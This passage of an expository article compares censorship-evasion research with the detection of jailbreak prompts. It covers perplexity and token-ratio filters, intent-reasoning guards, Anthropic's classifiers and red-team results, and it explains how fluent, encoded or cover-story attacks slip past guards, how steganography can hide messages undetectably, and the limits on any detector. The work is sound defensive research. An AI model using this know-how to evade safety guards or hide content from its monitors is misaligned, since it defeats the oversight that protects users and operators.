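PPL(*x*) = exp[ −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ]

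where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 5 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely options. A perplexity filter flags any prompt that scores above a threshold.

Averaging can hide a short random string in a long prompt. Suppose fluent text has a perplexity of 5 and a random string has a perplexity of 1,000. For a prompt with 180 fluent tokens and 20 random ones, the average in the formula is (180 × 1.609 + 20 × 6.908) / 200, or about 2.14. The perplexity of the whole prompt is e²·¹⁴, or about 8.5, and slightly unusual prose could easily have the same perplexity.

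Filters therefore also score short windows. If a filter cuts this prompt into windows of ten tokens, at least one window will lie entirely inside the random string and score 1,000. A shorter string is harder to catch because it can be split between windows. Ten random tokens might fall half in one window and half in the next, and each window would then score only about 71. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes checking individual tokens and using their context.

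### The first filters

Perplexity filters became popular in 2023, after researchers published a program that searched for strings to add to a harmful request so that a model would comply. Most of the strings were gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with this program and scored them with GPT-2, a small, older model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher in perplexity than the attacks. They tended to be very short, or to contain programming code, mathematics, misspellings or words in languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas dealt with most of these by training a classifier on length as well as perplexity, since the attacks were longer than the ordinary prompts with extreme scores. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 attacks written by people.

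Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared a filter that scored whole prompts with one that scored windows of ten tokens in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Both caught practically every machine-made string, but the whole-prompt filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter about 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues called losing one ordinary query in ten "untenable".

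They also tested attackers who knew about the filter and optimized their strings for low perplexity as well as compliance. These strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed one only about 20% of the time, and they worked hardly any better than the harmful request on its own. Fluency was hard for attackers to achieve in 2023, much as good imitation was for the designers of SkypeMorph.

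That did not last, because researchers wrote several programs that produce readable strings. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls low perplexity a "de facto constraint" on attacks because the filters are so well established.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks in which someone plants instructions in material that Google's Gemini models read for a user, such as an email. With the threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate emails, a perplexity filter caught 69% of attacks containing unreadable strings on one Gemini 1.5 model and 75% on another. On the first model, it caught none of the attacks from two methods that write fluent text. The filter did worse on the newer Gemini 2.0, where attacks with unreadable strings succeeded 98% of the time despite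 the filter, although nobody had adapted them to evade it.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 attack prompts written in ordinary prose, most of them from public sources. They ran the prompts against six models and scored them at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of these, including the 346 that were successful attacks. The fluent prompts scored about the same as harmless ones or lower, so no threshold could have separated the two groups. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the 2023 result of zero out of 23.

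Detection is more promising for machine-made strings that read fluently. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) looks for a sustained change partway through a prompt. Its detector measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of each next token and compares it with the usual uncertainty over the operator's fixed instructions. It keeps a running total of the excess, which can fall but not below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. An unusual name raises the total only briefly, while an optimised string often keeps uncertainty slightly raised for dozens of tokens, so the total keeps growing.

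They tested the new detector on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each of six models. On one version of Meta's LLaMA 2, whole-prompt perplexity ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On the same model, the best windowed filter had an F1 score of 0.74 and the new detector 0.82, where F1 combines precision and the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. On another model, both scored 0.77.

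The coin-toss result arose partly because Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately chose harmless prompts with the same range of perplexity as the fluent attacks. Half of the test prompts were attacks, which makes precision much higher than it would be on real traffic. As a first stage in front of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, the detector saved only 17% to 22% of Llama Guard calls when most traffic was harmless. The lightweight first stage in one version of Anthropic's system saved about 90%.

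### Encoded prompts

Attackers also disguise requests with ciphers and other encodings that the model can interpret but the guard may not. These encoded prompts are the closest match to randomised traffic, and the most successful test for them is even simpler than perplexity. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) counts characters per token. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, gives common words and word fragments their own tokens but has to break an unfamiliar string into much smaller pieces.

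In one example, a 613-character English passage is 128 tokens in the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher, the same passage is 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for that tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token. On about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, the method was over 99% accurate with all four tokenizers, while perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones. The method adds almost no computation, because the model has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

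The basic version fails on Chinese and Arabic because ordinary text in those scripts also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, to recognise such scripts before applying the threshold. They did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, so an attacker who used it might pass as an ordinary speaker of the language. The test also can't distinguish attacks from harmless encoded text. Programmers often paste encoded files and access keys into prompts, and the prompt collections used to measure accuracy may contain few of these.

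### Transfer to guards

The kind of measurement the firewall used to find randomised packets also works well on prompts. A guard can find gibberish and encoded text with one easily computed number, as long as it scores short passages. Averaging over the whole prompt has much the same weakness as the firewall's first-packet test, because an attacker can pass either one by adding some ordinary material in the right place.

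Blocking by default would work badly for prompts. It was tolerable on the network because a few exemptions covered most traffic. Wu and colleagues report that TLS alone accounted for 89% of connections at Boulder. No single format dominates prompts, so a guard would need exemptions for code, mathematics, lists, pasted data and every language its customers use. Each exemption would give attackers something to imitate.

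A guard also can't rely on sampling, as China's censor did. Missing three in four connections did the censor little harm, because a proxy that keeps failing is useless to its owner. But an attacker may want only one answer from a language model, and a guard that examined a quarter of prompts would have a 75% chance of missing that attacker's prompt.

A guard has better options than blocking high-perplexity prompts. Jain and colleagues suggested passing them to other defences, and the guard's owner can also have a model decode the text and then judge the result. A false alarm then uses some computing power and perhaps adds a short delay, which makes a false-alarm rate of several per cent much easier to accept. This still only helps with text that looks strange, because a harmful request in plain, fluent English would never reach the second stage.

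## Inconsistencies in prompts written to look harmless

A guard has to interpret a prompt's meaning to catch a harmful request in fluent English. Attackers who write such prompts often supply a cover story, such as a job, a research project or a novel in progress. A mismatch between the story and the request is an imitation flaw, much like the control channel missing from SkypeMorph's calls.

### What a cover story has to get right

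Of the twelve requirements that Houmansadr and colleagues set for imitated protocols, the one about links within a session applies best to prompts. Just as the control channel changes when a genuine Skype call does, the details of a genuine prompt usually follow from its purpose. A novelist writing a poisoning scene needs to know how the victim looks and how soon a doctor would become suspicious, but has little use for exact quantities, so a request for them is some evidence that the novel is not the real purpose.

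A user's story can also contradict itself between turns of a conversation, as when someone who starts as a worried parent later writes as a laboratory manager. A guard can notice this only if it reads the whole conversation. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a filter that does so (a jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its rules). The filter asks a language model several times what the user really wants and counts the verdicts as votes. If neither side leads by at least two votes, the filter shows the model the competing arguments and asks it to consider the request again.

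In a prompt, the equivalent of correct headers and file formats is correct wording. People who claim expertise should use the vocabulary of their field and take its basics for granted, so an anaesthetist is unlikely to ask what an opioid is. Wording that doesn't fit the writer's claimed country is weak evidence. A British doctor would normally write "paracetamol" and an American one "acetaminophen", but doctors move between countries.

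Other requirements have no useful counterpart in prompts. A censor can install the program that a disguise copies and compare the two, but a guard has no reference chemistry student to compare with someone posing as one. The requirements about operating systems and side protocols don't apply to plain text, and a guard can test reactions to errors only by replying to the user.

Honest users are also inconsistent. A nurse typing between patients misspells the names of drugs, and an engineer may ask a beginner's question about an unfamiliar branch of engineering. Some people invent a profession because they expect the model to refuse them otherwise. A guard might correctly detect the lie, but they intend no harm. A false story is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than a fake Skype call is of a circumvention tool.

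### Linguistic cues in a medical training program

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, tested cues of this kind on 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students interview patients simulated by a language model. They used 2,302 messages from 158 conversations. Two people had labelled each message as a jailbreak attempt or not, and six had rated it for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and how much it distracted from the task.

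The detector has two layers. In the first, four small language models each predict the average human rating on one of the four scales. The distraction model can use the earlier turns as well as the latest message. In the second layer, a conventional classifier uses the four predicted ratings to classify the message as an attack or not.

The final test used 11 held-out conversations. The most accurate classifier caught 50 of the 61 attacks in them and wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 honest messages (7.7%). About three quarters of the flagged messages were attacks, but only because attacks made up 22% of the test. If one message in a thousand were an attack, about 1% of flagged messages would be attacks at the same error rates.

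Better ratings of the four cues would help somewhat. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the classifiers the human ratings instead of the predicted ones, the most accurate classifier caught 54 attacks and wrongly flagged nine honest messages, which is still 4% of the honest messages.

The detector tended to miss students who politely asked the model for the answer instead of working through the case. These requests were professional and medically relevant, so the four ratings didn't reveal them. It also missed a courteous but medically nonsensical instruction to listen to a patient's forehead. Its false alarms included an unfinished sentence, a student who acted out walking into the room, and friendly remarks with no medical content.

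These results are weaker evidence about disguises than the detection rate suggests. Nguyen and colleagues defined a jailbreak attempt partly as a decline in professionalism, relevance, ethics or fit with the context, and their four cues measure nearly the same things. A student who jokes with a simulated patient isn't hiding anything, whereas a careful attacker would behave more like the polite students the detector missed. The test conversations came from the same platform as the training data and included no new kinds of disguise. But the honest messages were real and included typing errors and jokes, so the false-positive rate is more informative than most.

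### Guards that reason about intent

Another approach is to have a language model work out what the user is trying to achieve. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used about 163,000 prompts to train guard models to do this. The guard model writes out the harmless and harmful aspects of a prompt, then chooses one of four labels, from "completely unharmful" to "completely harmful". It refuses only prompts with the most severe label and can rewrite borderline ones to remove the risky part.

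The largest version of IntentionReasoner had an F1 score of 99.4 out of 100 on six collections of test prompts, while the best of twelve older guards scored 77.9. This comparison is unfair to the older guards because four of the six collections came from the same sources as IntentionReasoner's training data, and its false alarms were counted more leniently. An older guard made a false alarm whenever it labelled a harmless prompt unsafe, but IntentionReasoner made one only if it chose the most severe label. Calling a harmless prompt "borderline harmful" and rewriting it did not count.

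Shen and colleagues also applied five published attack methods to 50 harmful requests, for a total of 250 attacks. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 40% of the attacks succeeded with no guard, and two succeeded with the largest IntentionReasoner. WildGuard, an older guard that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, let 14 through. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, let 24 through, so reasoning was evidently not enough on its own to make a guard better.

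*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) builds the same step into the model that answers the user. To produce the training examples, a teacher model receives a disguised prompt together with the harmful request behind it and explains how the two are connected. Inferring intent is hard because the trained model must later find this connection without knowing that there is one.

Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, came closest to measuring the consistency between a request and its cover story. Their guard has a language model rewrite each prompt five times in plainer terms, keeping the user's aim but leaving out unnecessary context. Four other models then rate the original and the rewrites for risk from 0 to 10, and the guard averages the four ratings of each text. It blocks the prompt if any average reaches 6 and passes it unchanged if all are below 3. For the remaining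 prompts, it calculates

Δ = (average risk of the rewrites) − (risk of the original).

Suppose the original prompt scores 3.5, and the rewrites average 5.1 with a highest score of 5.8. Then Δ is 1.6, which suggests that the context made the request look safer than it was. The guard replaces the prompt with the riskiest rewrite, adds a warning and sends both to the main model, which can answer or refuse. If Δ is zero or negative, the guard sends the original prompt with a warning.

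Wang and colleagues tried three published attack methods on two models. On a version of Llama 3 without safety training, the guard stopped between 85% and 98% of attacks, depending on the method. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has safety training, no attack succeeded. Without the rewrites, the average share of attacks stopped fell from 91% to 51% on Llama and from 100% to 65% on DeepSeek.

The test for false alarms used 300 harmless prompts from a collection designed to look dangerous. With the guard in place, Llama refused 8% of these and DeepSeek 12%, each about two percentage points more than without it. With an older method, in which the model analyses the user's intention once before answering, Llama refused 46% and DeepSeek 38%.

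The guard takes a lot of computation because each prompt needs 24 risk ratings as well as the rewriting. It is also rather fragile. When Wang and colleagues added a fifth rating model, refusals of harmless prompts on Llama rose from 8% to 32%, and the share of attacks stopped in one test fell from 85% to 66%. The published settings were the best they tried, apparently on the same prompts as the main test, so the guard may do worse on other prompts.

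A more basic limitation is that a positive Δ shows only that the context affected the judgement of risk, not that the context was false. A real toxicologist's question about poisons also looks riskier when a rewrite leaves out their profession. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no clear linguistic boundary separates legitimate context from a disguise.

Neither they nor Shen and colleagues let attackers see the guard's decisions and try again. Existing attack methods can be new to a particular guard, but they are an easier test than people paid to defeat it, as in Anthropic's experiments. The harmless prompts covered alarming subjects, which matters, but the studies did not separately test prompts from honest users who contradict themselves or exaggerate their qualifications.

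### A limit on every detector

Better guards might eliminate some of these errors. But if disguised prompts are similar enough to genuine ones, no guard can tell them apart from the text alone. Information theory gives a way to calculate this limit on any guard's performance.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* among genuine prompts and *Q*(*x*) its probability among disguised ones. A detector flags a set of texts. Its true-positive rate is the total probability of that set under *Q*, and its false-positive rate is the total under *P*. The detector's advantage is the difference between the two rates, which is zero if it flags prompts at random.

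The best detector flags exactly those texts that are more likely under *Q* than under *P*. Flagging any other text would add at least as much to the false-positive rate as to the true-positive rate. This detector's advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

Suppose a guard can see only a prompt's length. Among genuine prompts, 50% are short, 30% medium and 20% long. Among disguised prompts, 40% are short, 30% medium and 30% long. The distance between the two distributions is ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. The best detector flags every long prompt. It catches 30% of the disguised prompts and wrongly flags 20% of the genuine ones, so its advantage is also 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

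Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for a series of messages. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, is easier:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

A result called Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(*P*, *Q*) ≤ √(*D*(*P*‖*Q*) / 2)

In the length example, the divergence is about 0.030, so the inequality caps the advantage at 0.12, slightly above the true value of 0.1.

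If the divergence is 0.02, the cap is √0.01 = 0.1. A guard that may flag only 0.1% of genuine prompts could then catch at most 10.1% of the disguised ones. Divergences of independent messages add up, so 25 such messages from one sender have a total divergence of 0.5, and the cap rises to √0.25 = 0.5. At 100 messages the cap reaches 1 and no longer limits how many disguised prompts the guard could catch.

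A detector can fall well below the cap. Suppose that 2% of disguised messages contain something that never occurs in genuine ones, and the rest are perfect imitations. The divergence is then −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. A detector can catch only 2% of single messages, compared with the cap of 10%, but with no false alarms. Over 25 messages, it catches 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40% of senders. This assumes that the messages are independent and that the guard knows they came from the same person, neither of which is certain in practice.

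Nobody knows the true distribution of honest prompts, so a safety team can't directly calculate the limit on its ability to detect disguised ones. The theory does show that an attacker would need a way to produce disguised prompts with the same distribution as honest ones.

### Hidden messages without a flaw

Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message, have studied this problem for decades. In their standard example, which Simmons introduced in 1983, two prisoners plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will put them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code, so encryption alone would give them away.

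In 1998 Cachin proposed measuring the security of such a system by the KL divergence between innocent messages and those with hidden content (described in *Discop*, Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023). If the divergence is zero, the warden can do no better than guess.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) used a slightly weaker standard that depends on ordinary cryptography. It required that a warden with a realistic amount of computing time have at most a negligible advantage in detecting hidden messages, even if the warden chooses what those messages say.

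Their method needs a secret key that both prisoners know. The key determines a function that assigns each letter a 0 or a 1, and the results look random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the writer drafts innocent letters until one has the value 1, then posts it. The recipient applies the same function to read the bit. A shared counter changes the function after each letter.

The posted letters have no special wording, because the function's values appear unrelated to what the letters say. To the warden, a letter chosen this way looks the same as one chosen at random. Hopper and colleagues proved that a warden who could tell the difference could also distinguish the function from a truly random one, which would break the underlying cryptography. The proof applies to any kind of cover that always leaves enough choice about what comes next.

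The method is slow. A 16-character message is 128 bits, so it would need 128 letters and about 256 drafts, plus extra letters for correcting errors. It also depends on a perfect sampler, which produces letters exactly as an innocent prisoner would. The timing of the letters must match too, because the definition of the cover includes it. Hopper and colleagues called the sampler the weakest point of all their constructions. For example, someone writing a tenth draft remembers the other nine, so the drafts aren't independent. In a later version of the paper, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed that secure steganography is impossible without the ability to sample from the cover.

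*Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model as the sampler. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one with a random number between 0 and 1. Each token occupies its own segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability, and the software outputs the token whose segment contains the random number.

Meteor's sender replaces the random number with encrypted bits of the hidden message. These look random, so each token should appear as often as it normally would. The recipient runs the same model on the same text, finds the token's stretch of the line and recovers the leading bits that all numbers in it share. For example, a token that covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75 reveals two bits, because all binary fractions in that range start with 10. A token that was almost certain to come next, such as "Rex"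 after "Tyrannosaurus", usually reveals none. The older method could get stuck at such a point, but Meteor continues to the next token.

Meteor guarantees that a warden can't distinguish its text from the model's ordinary output, but not that the text will pass for human writing. Kaptchuk and colleagues say nobody can perfectly measure the distribution of English, which keeps changing. They point out that the weaker guarantee is enough where people already publish text written by models.

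Flaws in the code can undermine even that guarantee. Ding and colleagues found that Meteor's code cut off, rescaled and rounded the model's probabilities, which changed the distribution. In their own system, Discop, the sender and recipient share a supply of random-looking numbers. The sender uses the next number unchanged to send a 0, and shifts it by half the line's length, wrapping around at the end, to send a 1. Both choices produce tokens with the model's original probabilities. The recipient works out which choice produced the token. If both choices would produce the same token, that token carries no message. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) continues this work and also aims to match a language model's random sampling.

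### What remains of the case against imitation

With a perfect sampler and a shared key, a message can be hidden in text without leaving any flaw, however many tests the warden runs. Houmansadr and colleagues called convincing imitation of a system like Skype "an insurmountable challenge", but their case against mimicry does not hold for every possible disguise.

But the proof of secrecy supports the advice to run the real protocol. The prisoners in the 2002 scheme send genuine letters and hide the message in which ones they choose, which is closer to tunnelling than to mimicry. SkypeMorph had a sampler only for packet sizes and timing. The proof also assumes that the warden only reads the letters. It doesn't cover a warden who writes to a prisoner and studies the reply, as a censor does when it tests a suspected Skype supernode.

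Attackers can now use another language model to write convincing, though imperfect, cover stories. It can supply a toxicologist's vocabulary or keep a character consistent over many turns, so errors in vocabulary or character will probably become less useful for detecting attacks. It is harder for attackers to share a secret key with the target model for decoding the hidden request, because that model belongs to whoever owns the classifier.

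The attacker also can't choose freely among honest prompts, because the prompt has to obtain specific harmful information. If honest professionals ask for that information every day, the attacker can copy one of their prompts word for word. The total variation distance is then zero without any cryptography, and no guard can tell the copy from the original by the text alone. If almost no honest user asks for it, the request itself is the flaw, and a better cover story won't remove it.

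## Traces left by the hidden content itself

A tunnel runs the genuine cover protocol, so it has none of the missing channels or wrong replies that would have exposed SkypeMorph. Houmansadr recommended tunnelling for this reason and helped design FreeWave, which used it. The user's computer placed an ordinary Skype call to a server abroad, and a software modem turned the user's data into sound. Skype carried the sound like a voice, and the server converted it back into data and passed it to the web.

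Geddes, Schuchard and Hopper (2013), in *Cover Your ACKs*, showed that a censor could still detect or disable such a system. They argued that people use phone calls and web proxies for different purposes, and that this difference affects the traffic even when the Skype cover is genuine.

### Three mismatches between a tunnel and its cover

An architectural mismatch occurs when the cover and the hidden service connect people in different patterns. A Skype call connects two people, and only about 5% of video calls lasted more than an hour. A Tor bridge serves many people, often for hours at a time. At their peaks, Syria and Iran each had around 8 to 12 daily users for every bridge in the Tor network, and China once had 120. A bridge posing as a Skype user would therefore seem to be on calls with many strangers at all hours.

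FreeWave had a different architectural problem. Its designers wanted to keep the server's address secret, so they made the server ignore direct calls, expecting Skype to route them through a supernode. But Skype had changed and now always tried to reach the other party directly first. A censor could call FreeWave's public Skype name, note which address Skype tried to contact, and flag everyone who exchanged packets with that address. Firewalls at both ends would partly solve this, but the owner of a cover service can change it again at any time, as Google and Amazon later did with domain fronting.

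A channel mismatch occurs when the hidden content and its cover need different levels of reliability. A phone call survives the loss of some packets, but a web page has to arrive complete. FreeWave's modem first sends a short known signal that marks where the data begins. If a censor drops 95% of packets for the two seconds around that signal, the receiver never finds the data, while people on an ordinary call lose a few seconds of conversation.

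SkypeMorph had a similar weakness. Its software regularly sent packets acknowledging the data it had received. Geddes and colleagues recorded one of these packets and sent a copy every 100 milliseconds. The copies made up only about 5% of the traffic, but together with a few dropped packets they stopped the transfer completely. A censor could do this to every call without working out which ones carried hidden data.

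The remaining type, a content mismatch, occurs when the hidden material differs from what the cover usually carries.

### Modem sound in a Skype call

Encryption hides the sound of a Skype call but not the lengths of its packets. Skype's variable-rate compression used more data for some sounds than for others, so the packet lengths partly reflected what people were saying. Earlier researchers had used this to identify the language of encrypted calls and to recognise phrases.

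FreeWave's designers had checked the minimum, average and maximum packet lengths and found them similar to those of ordinary calls. Geddes and colleagues rebuilt the modem from its published description and played its output through real Skype calls, along with 44 recordings of speech in five languages for comparison. The three measures were again similar, but the modem's packet lengths varied less, with a standard deviation 2.0 to 2.5 times lower than for speech. The difference was visible after about five seconds.

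This test takes little enough computation for a censor to run on every call, because it needs only a running standard deviation. Another simple measure, the average change in length from one packet to the next, took about ten seconds and gave a less clear result, since one speech recording scored lower than the modem.

The experiment is good evidence that the modem differed from speech, but it doesn't establish a false-positive rate for a national network. Even if none of 44 recordings sets off an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Real calls also include hold music and muted microphones. FreeWave's developers could presumably have made the modem's sound more variable, though the modem would have been somewhat slower.

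### A handshake inside an encrypted connection

Most of the popular tools since then have carried web traffic to a proxy inside TLS or a random-looking stream. When someone visits a secure website this way, their browser still performs a TLS handshake with the site, which travels inside the encrypted connection to the proxy. Direct visits very rarely have one handshake inside another. Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* that a censor could find the inner handshake without decrypting anything.

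The messages in a handshake have a strict order and fairly predictable sizes. The browser's opening message is usually between 200 and 550 bytes, while the server's reply, which includes its certificates, can be several thousand. A proxy's encryption typically adds only 20 to 60 bytes to a packet, so the order and approximate sizes of the messages remain visible.

The detector applies two tests to the first 25 packets that carry data. The first test sorts packets into four size groups in each direction, which gives eight kinds of packet and 8³ = 512 possible sequences of three. It then checks whether the most distinctive sequences occur about as often as in real handshakes. The second test adds up the data in each burst, meaning a run of packets in one direction, and measures how far the totals are from those of a typical handshake, allowing for some messages varying in size more than others.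 The detector flags a connection only if it resembles a handshake on both tests. A censor could train the detector on ordinary TLS traffic in its own network, without a sample from any circumvention tool.

Xue and colleagues ran the detector for 30 days in 2023 at Merit, an internet provider that serves over a million users. They also visited 1,000 popular websites through 23 proxy configurations. The detector caught between 74% and 85% of connections from four widely used tools in their basic form. It flagged 0.054% of the TLS connections made by Merit's customers, and 0.44% of the traffic that inspection software could not identify. These are upper limits on the false-positive rates, because the researchers counted every flagged customer connection as a mistake. When they examined the flagged servers, most appeared not to be proxies, and many belonged to streaming, gaming and content-delivery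 companies.

Extra layers of disguise made little difference. Shadowsocks inside two further protocols was still detected 70% of the time. Padding each packet with up to 63 random bytes lowered the detection rate for one configuration from 86% to 69%. Two tools with much heavier padding required separate detectors that relied on packet direction and largely ignored packet size. These detectors caught 51% of connections from one tool and 44% from the other, obfs4, but with false-positive rates of 0.20% and 0.61%.

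The most effective defence was multiplexing, which combines several streams of data in one connection, so other packets fall between those of the handshake. Combining two streams reduced detection of VMess, a randomising tool, from 77% to 23%, and combining eight reduced it to 17%. But multiplexing does not help if only one stream is active, and it cannot reduce the number of round trips, just as padding cannot make a packet smaller. After the outer handshake, an ordinary web connection usually sends one short request and receives a response, whereas a proxied one must complete another handshake first. According to Xue and colleagues, two simple rules about round trips and the size of the first burst would rule out 82.5% of legitimate TLS connections as suspects but only 1.5% of proxied ones, and a censor could then examine the rest more closely.

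The high detection rates come from tests in which the browser could use only TLS 1.2. The newer TLS 1.3 has a shorter handshake that resembles other traffic more often, so detecting it causes many more false alarms. When the browser was free to choose, about 38% of connections used TLS 1.2, and this share has presumably fallen since. Xue and colleagues warn that, even with a false-positive rate of about one in 2,000, a national censor would probably flag more legitimate connections than proxied ones. But a censor needs to detect only one proxied connection to learn the proxy's address, and a browsing session can produce hundreds.

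### Two round-trip times

Using a proxy also affects timing. When a computer sends data over TCP, the machine at the other end quickly acknowledges it. On a direct connection, the website's server sends both the acknowledgement and the response, so the gap between them is only the time the server takes to prepare its response. On a proxied connection, the proxy sends the acknowledgement, but the response has to come from the website beyond it. If a round trip to the proxy takes 40 milliseconds and one from the proxy to the website takes another 30, the acknowledgement arrives after 40 milliseconds and the response after at least 70.

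In *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025), Xue, Stanley and colleagues built a detector that measures this gap. Encryption hides which response belongs to which request, so the detector estimates the delay by finding the time shift at which the patterns of requests and responses match best. It counts a gap of more than 15 milliseconds as evidence of a proxy. That is roughly the delay caused by 600 miles between the proxy and the website.

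In their measurements, about 95% of direct connections and 50% of proxied ones had a gap below 15 milliseconds. A larger gap is therefore ten times as likely on a proxied connection (50% vs. 5%), and a smaller one is about half as likely (50% vs. 95%). The detector multiplies these ratios as the connection continues, so two large gaps would give a ratio of 100, and it raises an alarm when the product is high enough.

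The researchers tested ten proxy protocols with users in five cities, proxies in three others and 5,000 popular websites. They also ran the detector on 102 million connections at Merit. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, the detector caught only about a fifth of proxied connections, but it flagged at least one connection on 71% to 83% of website visits. This rose to 84% to 93% when the user's computer, rather than the proxy, looked up the websites' addresses, because those addresses often belonged to servers far from the proxy.

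The figures for whole visits look better than they are, because honest visits also involve many connections. If an honest visit opens 30 connections, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the visit has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A censor would do better to count alarms for each server, because all of a proxy user's connections go to the same address, while an honest visitor's usually go to several.

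Most of the undetected connections were to companies that keep copies of popular websites in many cities. The proxy could often reach a copy within 5 milliseconds, so the gap was too small to detect. Email caused about a third of the false alarms, although it made up less than 1% of the traffic. Exempting it lowered the false-positive rate to between 0.6% and 0.7%.

The choice of proxy protocol had little effect on detection, except that obfs4 was easier to detect than the others. Its optional timing disguise adds random delays, which widen the gap. Multiplexing two streams reduced detection here too, but it left another trace, because the typical multiplexed connection carried more requests and responses than 97% of the connections at Merit. The detector detected nothing when a tool sent uploads and downloads over separate connections.

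In *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) studied home devices that relay other people's traffic and found a more general weakness. When they rescheduled the packets, gap-based methods caught only 8% of relayed connections, down from 99%. Their own method compares the amounts of data entering and leaving a device over time, and its F1 score stayed above 0.92 when they disguised timing and packet sizes. But it requires seeing traffic on both sides of the relay. A home internet provider can do this, but a censor watching a connection to a foreign proxy normally sees only one side.

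The inner handshake and the delay come from the proxy's basic job of connecting a user to a distant website. They are therefore harder to remove than a flaw in a copied message, but developers can hide them if they accept slower connections and more wasted data.

### What a disguised request has to produce

A guard can similarly ignore the disguise and look directly for the content the attacker needs. Whatever story or code surrounds a harmful request, the answer must be accurate and detailed enough for the attacker to use.

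Anthropic's guards are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get harmful answers to the great majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that people without expertise can't check the answers and would need reliable help with many steps. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since real attackers might fill some of the gaps from other sources.

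The constitution that guides the training data lists high-school chemistry among the permitted subjects and purifying restricted chemicals among the restricted ones. A model without safety training writes examples of both. Software then translates and paraphrases them, combines them with known types of attack and generates new attacks. The classifier therefore trains on similar content in many disguises, always with the same label. Harmless material from contractors helps limit false alarms.

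During training, the output guard's score at each token gradually shifts from the latest estimate of harm to the highest estimate so far in the answer. This matches how the guard is used, where a single high score ends the answer.

In 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic reduced the false alarms, it invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype of the system. It set ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of them found a way to make the prototype answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict for real use.

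The most successful participants reworded questions to seem harmless, or got very long answers that the automated grader scored highly. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these participants had mostly exploited the grading, and acknowledged that the grader had trouble distinguishing harmless knowledge from information that would help an attacker.

A sample of the attacks was then replayed against different combinations of defences. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training, 2% with an input guard and 0.5% with both input and output guards. The input guard stopped most of the attacks that got past the safety training, and the output guard stopped about three quarters of the rest.

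The later version, which added 0.38 percentage points to refusals, covered only chemical weapons. That estimate came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The same improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it covered the prototype's wider range of weapons. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses, eventually found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of guards.

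### Why it helps to read both sides

If an attacker disguises only the prompt, the model still has to work out the request to answer it, and a guard can recognise the harmful content in the plain answer. If the attacker disguises only the answer, by asking the model to write it in code, the prompt has to explain the code. A guard that reads the prompt can then interpret the answer or block the attempt. Sharma and colleagues trained their input guard to block prompts of this kind.

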